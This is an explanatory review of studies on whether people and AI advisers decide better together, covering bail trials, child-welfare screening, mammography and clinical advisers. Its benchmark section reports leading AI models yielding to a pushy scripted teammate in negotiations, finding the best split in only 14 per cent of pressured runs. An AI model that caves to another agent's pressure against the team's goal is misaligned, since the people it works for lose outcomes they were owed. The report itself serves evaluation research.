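| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better one, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Pair against the better one, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, AI advice helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. If the law requires a person to decide, a hospital needs to know whether the AI improves that person's decisions. If the hospital is free to automate, it also needs to know whether the pair does better than the AI alone. A study that compares the pair only with the person can make a system look successful when the AI would do better without the person.

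Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks from an earlier study, which recruited people in the same way for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

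The formula for team accuracy can estimate how often people picked the right answer when they disagreed with the AI, assuming that their errors were independent of the AI's and that they only chose between the two answers. By this estimate, they picked correctly in about 60 per cent of disagreements about hotel reviews, when always siding with the AI would have given 69 per cent. For birds, they picked correctly in about 86 per cent of disagreements, when always keeping their own answer would have given 61 per cent. These estimates are rough because real errors were probably not independent, but they suggest that the people classifying birds gained by choosing well and not just by being good at recognising birds.

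The type of task also mattered. When the task was to choose between fixed options, pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (0.19), though this could have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work may divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

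Results varied enormously between the experiments behind this average. The average is also old and covers few of the language models that people use today. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Because the experiments had to measure the person and the AI separately, they also excluded tasks that neither could do alone.

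At least one more recent study found a gain where Vaccaro and colleagues usually found losses, which is when the AI alone outperforms people alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check default judgments, which a court issues when one side fails to respond to a lawsuit. People alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they checked. People using the assistant generally did better than either alone, because they adopted many of its correct recommendations and caught most of its mistakes. A person who is less accurate than an AI can therefore still improve on its decisions, although the average experiment up to 2023 gives no reason to expect this. A buyer can check by comparing the person and AI together with each alone, as a reader study can when clinicians judge the same images with and without AI.

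### Feedback and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference to how well people chose. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and argue that most of the experiments never gave people a chance to learn. Participants typically judged 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answers as they went along.

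| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The figures are again values of *g* comparing the pair with the better of the two alone, with 95 per cent credible intervals. Explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people got no feedback and somewhat better results when they did. This makes sense if explanations sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. Without feedback, people can judge only whether an explanation sounds reasonable. If they learn the outcomes, they can discover, for instance, that the AI tends to be wrong when its explanation relies on a single word in a review.

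The evidence for this is still thin. Both intervals for experiments with feedback include zero, and the figure for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational. But most studies averaged performance over the whole session, including the early cases before anyone had learned anything, so the analysis may understate the value of feedback.

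Explanations that support only one answer may also strengthen beliefs people already hold. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, and then everyone could question the model. The opposing arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

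Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The gain could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. This strategy produces real complementarity, because people usually keep their own answers when they have good reason to. But it works only when people know things that the model does not, which becomes rarer as models improve.

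Feedback is easy to provide in an experiment on bird photographs because the correct answers are already known. A medic using a triage adviser often never learns the correct answer. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Feedback, their most promising remedy, is therefore least available for the decisions that are hardest to evaluate.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

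Every comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed came from an artificial setting. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

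The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the corrected ones, but some were far off. Doing this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately misleading the people who protect children.

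The screeners used the tool but did not always follow it. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of cases that the corrected scores put in the mandatory group, up from 58 per cent. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool displayed as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it had marked as mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

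The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the screeners had noticed something real. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the original records, which often contained the correct information the tool lacked. In the terms used by Amin and colleagues, the fault reduced the overlap between the tool's information and the screeners'. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Those hired later, who have always worked with a score, might do less well. The tool's scores came without an explanation, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have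 discouraged screeners from opening the records.

The study is good evidence that trained people can catch some errors in real work, but it does not show complementarity. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no record of what each screener would have decided without the score, so they could not calculate follow and keep rates. They also did not compare the screeners with the tool acting alone. The corrected score is itself a prediction, so it does not establish whether a child was in danger. A screener who disagreed with a wrong score may have spotted the error or decided on other grounds, such as what the caller said, which the county wanted screeners to consider anyway.

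### Why beating both is a limited standard

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity, where a person and an AI decide better together than either does alone, should not be the main test of whether they work well together. A doctor can learn from past complementarity that the pair has done well, but not whether to trust the AI on the next patient. The result may also no longer hold after a developer updates the model or doctors change how they use it.

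Complementarity also depends on how accurate the person and the AI are alone. If the person is right 40 per cent of the time and the AI 45 per cent, they achieve it by reaching 50 per cent together, although nobody should rely on them. A pair that is right 94 per cent of the time does not achieve it if the AI alone is right 95 per cent of the time.

An average can also hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose an AI is right for 82 per cent of patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and for 72 per cent of the rest, giving an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. When a doctor makes the final choice, the figures become 85 and 65 per cent, and overall accuracy rises to 81 per cent. The pair has achieved complementarity overall, but its decisions for the smaller group are less accurate than the AI's alone.

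The gain may also be too small to justify the extra effort. If the doctor spends five minutes on each of 100 cases to raise accuracy from 80 to 81 per cent, she spends more than eight hours to get one more correct answer than the AI would alone. That may be worthwhile in cancer diagnosis but not in sorting routine letters. Ferrario and colleagues recommend measuring "efficient complementarity", which accounts for both the effort and the size of the gain.

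One proposal is to keep complementarity as part of the evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside its stability after updates, its fit with the task and the competence of the people involved. This seems sensible where correct answers exist. But when medics disagree only about priorities, there is no correct answer, so an evaluator cannot fill in the four boxes of the fracture table.

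## Measuring decisions whose alternatives were never tried

Even where correct answers exist, a hospital that already uses an AI adviser usually can't fill in the fracture table. The hospital records what the doctor decided after seeing the AI's advice, and may later learn whether she was right. It has no record of what she would have decided without the advice, or of how patients would have fared if doctors had always followed the AI's answer. These missing results are *counterfactual outcomes*, meaning what would have happened if someone had made a different decision, or if the person or the AI had handled the same case alone.

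Face matching mostly avoids this problem because a tester can run two products on the same stored photographs. A hospital could compare its error rate before and after introducing AI, but its patients, staff and equipment may have changed in the meantime.

### How a decision can hide its own outcome

Sometimes the decision also determines which outcomes anyone records. Suppose 200 people arrested in a county have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge detains 50 of them and releases the other 150, of whom 30 (20 per cent) miss their court date or commit another offence. A company offers software that would release all 200, and the county wants to know how many of them would miss their court date or commit another offence.

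If the detained people are like the released ones, 20 per cent of them would also have failed, which makes 40 failures in all. But the judge may have detained those 50 for reasons that aren't in the file, such as threats they made in court. If 60 per cent of them would have failed, the total is 60. The county's records are compatible with any total from 30 to 80. Records of a million similar cases would have the same gap, because they would still lack outcomes for detained people.

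This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which records contain outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews how researchers studying AI in the courts have dealt with it. Some assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same risk score. Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption when studying a sentencing tool in Virginia and acknowledged it as a limitation.

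Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a better method for bail decisions. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 144 fail. The researchers can have software choose the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. If 50 of those 100 had failed, the software's 800 releases would include 130 failures, 14 fewer than the strict judge's. All of these outcomes are known because the lenient judge released everyone the software would release.

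With this approach, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their software could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They measured crime mainly as failure to appear in court. The judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk.

The method can't fully test software that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detained. For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions. The method also works best when judges have only one goal. The law required these judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, but a judge passing sentence also considers punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may reflect a different aim. Finally, the method estimates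 what would happen if software replaced the judge, not what would happen if judges saw its advice and could ignore it.

### Two gains, and why both matter

An organisation that has a person and an AI working together could instead use either one alone. In Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, the case for keeping the pair therefore depends on two averages:

- gain over the person = pair's average result − person's average result alone
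- gain over the AI = pair's average result − AI's average result alone

The organisation should drop the AI if the gain over the person is negative, and drop the person if the gain over the AI is negative and the law allows it. The pair is the best of the three arrangements only when both gains are positive. In the fracture example, pairing the AI with the doctor who chose less well gave a result 7 percentage points better than that doctor alone but 3 points worse than the AI alone. An organisation can also require gains above zero, for example to cover the cost of the doctor's time.

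Since the gains are estimates, Khosravi and Huo calculate a lower limit for each, allowing a 5 per cent chance of error, and declare the pair better only if both limits are above zero. Requiring both means that making two comparisons doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, as it usually would. If the pair is really no better than the AI, for example, the evaluator can wrongly declare it better only if the lower limit for that comparison is above zero by chance, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

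### Repeating a sample of cases

To estimate the gains, evaluators have to find out how the person and the AI would each have done alone. Khosravi and Huo call this *replay*. In a human replay, a clinician might read a scan without the AI, or an engineer might redo a programming task from the beginning. An AI replay can take almost no extra work if the system recorded the model's answer before the doctor saw it. Replaying a coding agent, which writes and tests software over many steps, takes more computing.

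Repeating every case both ways may cost more than the evaluation is worth, so Khosravi and Huo repeat a random sample. They first use a small pilot, in which the person, the AI and the pair each handle every case, to learn to predict how the person or the AI will do alone. They then give each later case a known probability of replay and use replays to correct the predictions. For one case:

estimated gain = pair's result − predicted result alone − weight × (actual result alone − predicted result alone)

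Each correction is weighted by 1 divided by the replay probability if the case is replayed, and by zero if it isn't. At a replay probability of 0.2, about one case in five has an actual result, so its correction gets a weight of 5 to represent that case and the four without one.

Suppose the pair gets a case right, which counts as 1, and the prediction is that the doctor alone would have scored 0.6. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 0.4. If the case is replayed and the doctor alone gets it wrong, the estimate becomes 1 − 0.6 − 5 × (0 − 0.6), or 3.4. No single case can have a gain of 3.4, but with a 0.2 chance of a replay, the average estimate is 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1, the true difference between a correct answer and a wrong one. The average stays correct however bad the predictions are, but bad predictions make the estimate noisier, so the evaluator needs more cases.

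Khosravi and Huo also work out which cases to replay. Replay should be more likely when the missing result is hard to predict, inexpensive to obtain, and useful for settling the comparison that needs more evidence. Other things being equal, a replay that costs four times as much should happen half as often. In simulations where one comparison was clearly harder to settle, their rule correctly found 77 per cent of the time that the pair beat both alternatives, compared with 65 per cent for an established method that ignores how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, their rule did worse, at 39 per cent compared with 44 per cent. The rule's budget also excludes the pilot, which used 500 fully repeated tasks in these simulations.

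Replay works well for software that has to pass tests, or for a fracture that a later scan will confirm, but it doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. A second judge could hear a bail case again without the algorithm's advice and decide to release the defendant. But if the first judge detained him, nobody would learn whether he would have come to court, so the evaluator would still need some way to score the second judge's decision.

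### The cost of a small gain

The number of cases an evaluation needs depends mainly on the smaller of the two gains. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly declaring the pair better, and wants at least an 80 per cent chance of recognising a pair that really is better than both alternatives. If the difference between the pair's result and the result alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, Khosravi and Huo's approximate bound is:

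number of cases = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5² ÷ gain²

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent risk. The 1.282 gives each comparison a 90 per cent chance of success, so that both succeed at least 80 per cent of the time. The standard deviation is about 0.5 if answers are either right or wrong and the pair's result differs from the solo result in a quarter of cases.

Detecting a gain of 0.08, or eight percentage points, takes about 335 cases. Detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 5,350, because a quarter of the gain requires 16 times as many cases. If the pair beats the doctor alone by 0.08 and the AI alone by 0.02, the hospital needs about 5,350 cases to justify keeping both. With only 335, it could probably show that the pair beats the doctor, but not that it beats the AI.

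These figures assume that the evaluator has a result alone for every case. Replaying only one case in five adds noise. If the squared error of the predictions averages 0.1, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.65, and detecting the smaller gain then takes about 13,900 cases, about 2,800 of them replayed. This roughly halves the number of replays, but a hospital would have to wait for 2.6 times as many patients.

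### Clinicians and programmers

Khosravi and Huo applied the two comparisons to two published studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. The studies cover six settings and 8,723 *reads* (a read is one clinician's judgment of one case). Clinicians and models gave probabilities, which Khosravi and Huo scored as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. For a patient who has it, a probability of 80 per cent scores 0.96 and a probability of 70 per cent scores 0.91. Standard errors are in brackets.

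| Setting | Reads | Gain over clinician | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.006 (0.003) | −0.018 (0.006) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 (0.003) | −0.014 (0.006) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.019 (0.007) | −0.025 (0.009) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.011 (0.008) | −0.016 (0.007) |
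| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.084 (0.011) | −0.021 (0.011) |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 (0.011) | −0.033 (0.011) |

In every setting, clinicians did better with the AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

The six results are consistent, but the evidence is weaker than that consistency suggests. The settings come from only two studies, and two of the gains over the clinician could be due to chance. Khosravi and Huo describe the AI's lead as far larger than its standard errors, but it is only about two to three times as large. The scoring also rewards well-judged probabilities, which clinicians don't normally have to state, and a slightly better probability may not change the patient's treatment. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so one reading may have influenced the next.

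CentaurEval, a coding benchmark, had the opposite result. The AI agent alone passed 0.67 per cent of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89 per cent, and the two together passed 31.11 per cent. The benchmark was built to test collaboration, so it probably favours tasks on which people and agents need each other. The agent was also very weak alone, which made it easy for the pair to beat. The published figures are totals, so they don't allow a task-by-task comparison of the three arrangements.

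### A randomized trial of bail advice

A court can't hold the same bail hearing twice, but it can randomly choose which hearings include the AI's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it was the first randomized field trial of how an AI risk assessment affects judges' decisions.

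The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines the scores into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail, which the person must deposit before release, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers computed the recommendation in all 1,891 cases, but the judge saw it in only about half.

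Selective labels remain a problem because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization still lets researchers measure the effect of the advice. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, 800 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers don't know that number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the advice and 620 with it, the advice has reduced the number of people unnecessarily required to pay cash by 20. The reduction would still be 20 if the unknown number were 700.

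This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The assignment must be random, which the researchers controlled. The advice must affect people only through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell defendants about a high score if knowing it might change their behavior. And the advice in one case must not affect the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this last assumption more plausible, but a judge who sees the scores in half of all hearings might learn from them and decide the other half differently. Decisions in the two halves would then be more alike, and the measured effect of the advice would be too small.

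| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The advice moved the judge's decisions a little closer to the recommendations without changing how often the judge required cash bail. It did not significantly change the overall error rate, how often cash bail was unnecessary, or how often signature bonds were followed by misconduct, whether misconduct meant a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

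The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put limits on how well it would have done. These limits depend on the cases where judge and tool disagreed. Without advice, the judge chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the tool recommended cash bail, and the outcomes of those cases are on record. If 5 per cent of these people, the rate for the whole trial, committed a new violent crime, the tool would have been right about 10 of them and wrong about 185. In 89 other cases, the judge required cash and the tool recommended a signature bond, so what would have happened under a signature bond is unknown. On the same 5 per cent assumption, the tool would have made 86 more mistakes than the judge even if it was right in all 89 cases, and 264 more if it was wrong in all of them.

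The trial's actual limits led to the same conclusion for violent crime. The tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge, with or without its advice, mostly by requiring cash bail for people who would not have committed a violent crime. The paper's introduction also reports this for missed court dates, though its results section singles out violent crime. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

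This comparison treats an unnecessary demand for cash and a violent crime by someone on a signature bond as equally bad, which works against any strict tool when violent crime is rare. In the example, someone who thinks a violent crime is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary demand for cash would prefer the tool's choices in the 195 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows for different weights, but choosing them means settling the kind of dispute about goals that divides medics. The method also counts cash bail as correct if the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if he could pay the deposit, go free and offend anyway.

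With these equal weights, the judge and tool together beat the tool alone on violent crime but showed no gain over the judge alone. The clinical studies also failed the test, but there the pair beat the clinician alone and fell short of beating the AI alone. Dane County would apparently have lost no accuracy without the tool's advice, and the hospitals might have gained some if clinicians had not made the final decisions.

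Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present their results as an illustration of the method. The trial covers only one county and one tool. Kleinberg and colleagues' more favourable estimate came from machine-learning software trained for their study, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most tools in use are older, simpler formulas. A better tool might give better advice, but judges would still have to follow it when it was right, and the Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations shown.

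### Three tiers of testing

Trials with real decision-makers are slow and expensive, so developers can't run one for every new version of a model. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for testing AI together with people, propose three tiers:

| Tier | What testers do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | Give the AI tasks to do alone | To screen for basic ability, quickly and cheaply |
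| Simulated partner | Let the AI work with a stand-in for a person, such as another AI | To try out different ways of working together |
| Real participants | Let people do the task with the AI | Before deployment, or to measure how well teams do in a new field |

A self-driving car, for example, needs thorough testing on its own, but it also shares the road with human drivers, and human operators monitor the fleet. Kulveit and colleagues want standalone tests kept but no longer treated as the only ones that matter.

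Simulated partners let testers run thousands of trials overnight without recruiting anyone or obtaining ethics approval. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that today's language models probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness, emotions and the variety of real users. They would use simulated partners for early screening and never as a substitute for people. A simulated doctor who always checks the AI's reasoning would hide the risk that real doctors rely on it too much, making a persuasive but wrong system look safe.

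Tests with real participants can also leave out one of the two comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues mainly ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI, which covers only the comparison with the person working alone.

### What a simulated teammate can reveal

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 AI models on the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, the most detailed recent test with simulated partners. The benchmark's 240 tasks come from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. Each task puts the model in a team of two to five, in which one teammate follows a script and any others are language models. AI judges label each of the model's messages, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line. Code then checks the final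 result.

The model first does each task alone, with all the facts. It then does the task in a team where nothing goes wrong, and again in one where the scripted teammate causes a problem, such as pressing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding information. Wu and colleagues score the model only on tasks it can solve alone, so that a failure reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

In one negotiation task, two groups of campers divide food, water and firewood, and the model has to find the split worth the most to both groups combined. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points. When the other negotiator threatened to leave, it accepted a split worth 37. Across all the negotiation tasks, the five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 100 per cent of runs when working alone, 84 per cent with a normal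 teammate and 14 per cent with a pushy one. The tasks were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that pressure from the teammate caused most of the failures.

The same models refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct in at least 93 per cent of tests. But they passed only 45 per cent of tests in which a teammate who knew an important fact became upset and withdrew. Gemini 4 Argon with extra reasoning had the best overall score, 82.2 out of 100. Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points, so a buyer could not have predicted these results from standalone tests.

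A fixed script makes such comparisons fair, since every model faces the same difficult teammate and a tester can repeat the test when a new model comes out. It also limits what the scores mean, because the scripted teammate can't misread the model's advice, grow to trust it too much or get better at using it. No person does the tasks alone, so the benchmark can't measure how much better the team does than a person would. The model's score when working alone isn't a realistic baseline either, because in that version it receives facts that only its teammates would normally have.

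The scores also depend on what the designers count as success. Under pressure, the leading models' deals were still worth 95 per cent of the best possible total on average, so the 14 per cent score makes the loss to the team look larger than it was. In the original negotiations, only one of 13 pairs of people reached the best joint deal, compared with 24 per cent of the leading models' runs on the same tasks. However, those people were bargaining for themselves and had no reason to maximise the total.

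Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real teammates vary more than the ones in their benchmark, and that they have not yet tested whether a model's score predicts how much it adds to teams on other tasks, beyond what its general ability would predict. Until someone tests this, a hospital could reasonably use the benchmark to rule out models that give in to a pushy colleague, but it would need to test the remaining models with doctors to choose among them.

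## Clinical trials of image readers and diagnostic advisers

Researchers have tested both kinds of system with real clinicians and patients. Image readers, such as software that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays), are close to recognition tools because a pathologist can later establish whether a tumour was there. Diagnostic advisers built on large language models comment on a whole case and suggest what to do next. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly distinguishes perceptual tasks from open-ended reasoning. Among perceptual tasks, it finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

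### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in European screening programmes, but radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could safely reduce their workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

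The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring below 10, and two read those scoring 10. The software also flagged about the riskiest 1 per cent, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to display only after reading the image themselves. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues, and radiologists always decided whom to recall.

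The first four rows of the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The last two rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

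| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women.

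An *interval cancer* is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because it shows what screening missed. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI-supported group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82).

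The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI support met that criterion. Lund University presents the 12 per cent reduction as a benefit of AI support, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction non-significant but describes the trial as a milestone. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031) and comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening.

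It is less clear whether all of those extra cancers needed finding. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and finding them would have led only to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found the pathology somewhat reassuring. The AI-supported group had 21 more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

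Even in this trial, pathology can establish that a tumour is cancerous, but not what would have happened if nobody had found it. If AI support mostly brings diagnoses forward, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group.

### What made the trial possible

The software produces only a score and some marks on an image, and the radiologist usually decides whether to recall the woman. Researchers could write down in advance what each score would lead to and count how often radiologists did something else.

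The work also followed a fixed routine before the software arrived. All the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and normally included two views of each breast. The hospital's image archive automatically assigned each examination to a group, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read. Other countries have similar routines that software can fit into. In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and may then hold a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

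Most importantly, researchers could later establish, for nearly every woman, whether she had cancer. Women whom radiologists recalled had further tests, and pathology reports confirmed any cancer. If a woman who was not recalled developed cancer within two years, a registry recorded the diagnosis. The bail studies had no comparable way to check decisions to detain defendants.

Even when researchers judge an image reader against confirmed cancers, they must decide how long to wait for those cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. With that follow-up, the first radiologist's sensitivity was 43.7 per cent and the software's was 54.1 per cent. These figures are much lower than MASAI's, probably in part because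 more later cancers count as missed when the follow-up is longer. They also describe a single reader instead of a pair.

Even with these advantages, the main result came out almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. Interval cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants. Recruitment on this scale was much easier because an ethics authority waived written consent and only 172 women opted out.

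### Early trials of advisers for doctors

In one of the early randomized trials of a language-model adviser, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues compared the diagnostic reasoning of clinicians alone, clinicians with a language model, and the model alone. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, a 2026 commentary by Maw, Pandita and Burden, recounts that the model did not improve the clinicians' reasoning and that it outperformed them on its own. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models are more capable, but it matches the re-analysed reader studies, in which clinicians with AI also performed worse than the AI alone.

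Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated centre, discussed such results in a 2025 talk reported by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He argued that AI should do the tasks it excels at while doctors supervise from a distance, without approving every decision. He cited a comparison at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles in which reviewers rated 77 per cent of an AI system's recommendations as optimal, against 67 per cent of the physicians' decisions. The ratings did not measure how the patients fared.

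Maw and colleagues think the problem lies in how hospitals introduce the tools. They point to a 2026 trial by Everett and others in which clinicians received training and followed a set order, either consulting the AI first or forming their own opinion first. Diagnostic accuracy improved markedly. The result is encouraging, but comparing two separate trials cannot establish that the training made the difference, because the clinicians, cases and software may also have differed.

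### An adviser in Kenyan clinics

The most informative evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda's adviser, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background of the electronic patient record. When the clinician completes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the model checks the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is an optional warning, and red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

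*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the many attempts it took to decide when and how an AI system should advise clinicians. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The developers then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts about missing medical history also appeared so often that the developers made the rule more lenient. With a different trigger or threshold, clinicians could have had a very different experience of the same language model.

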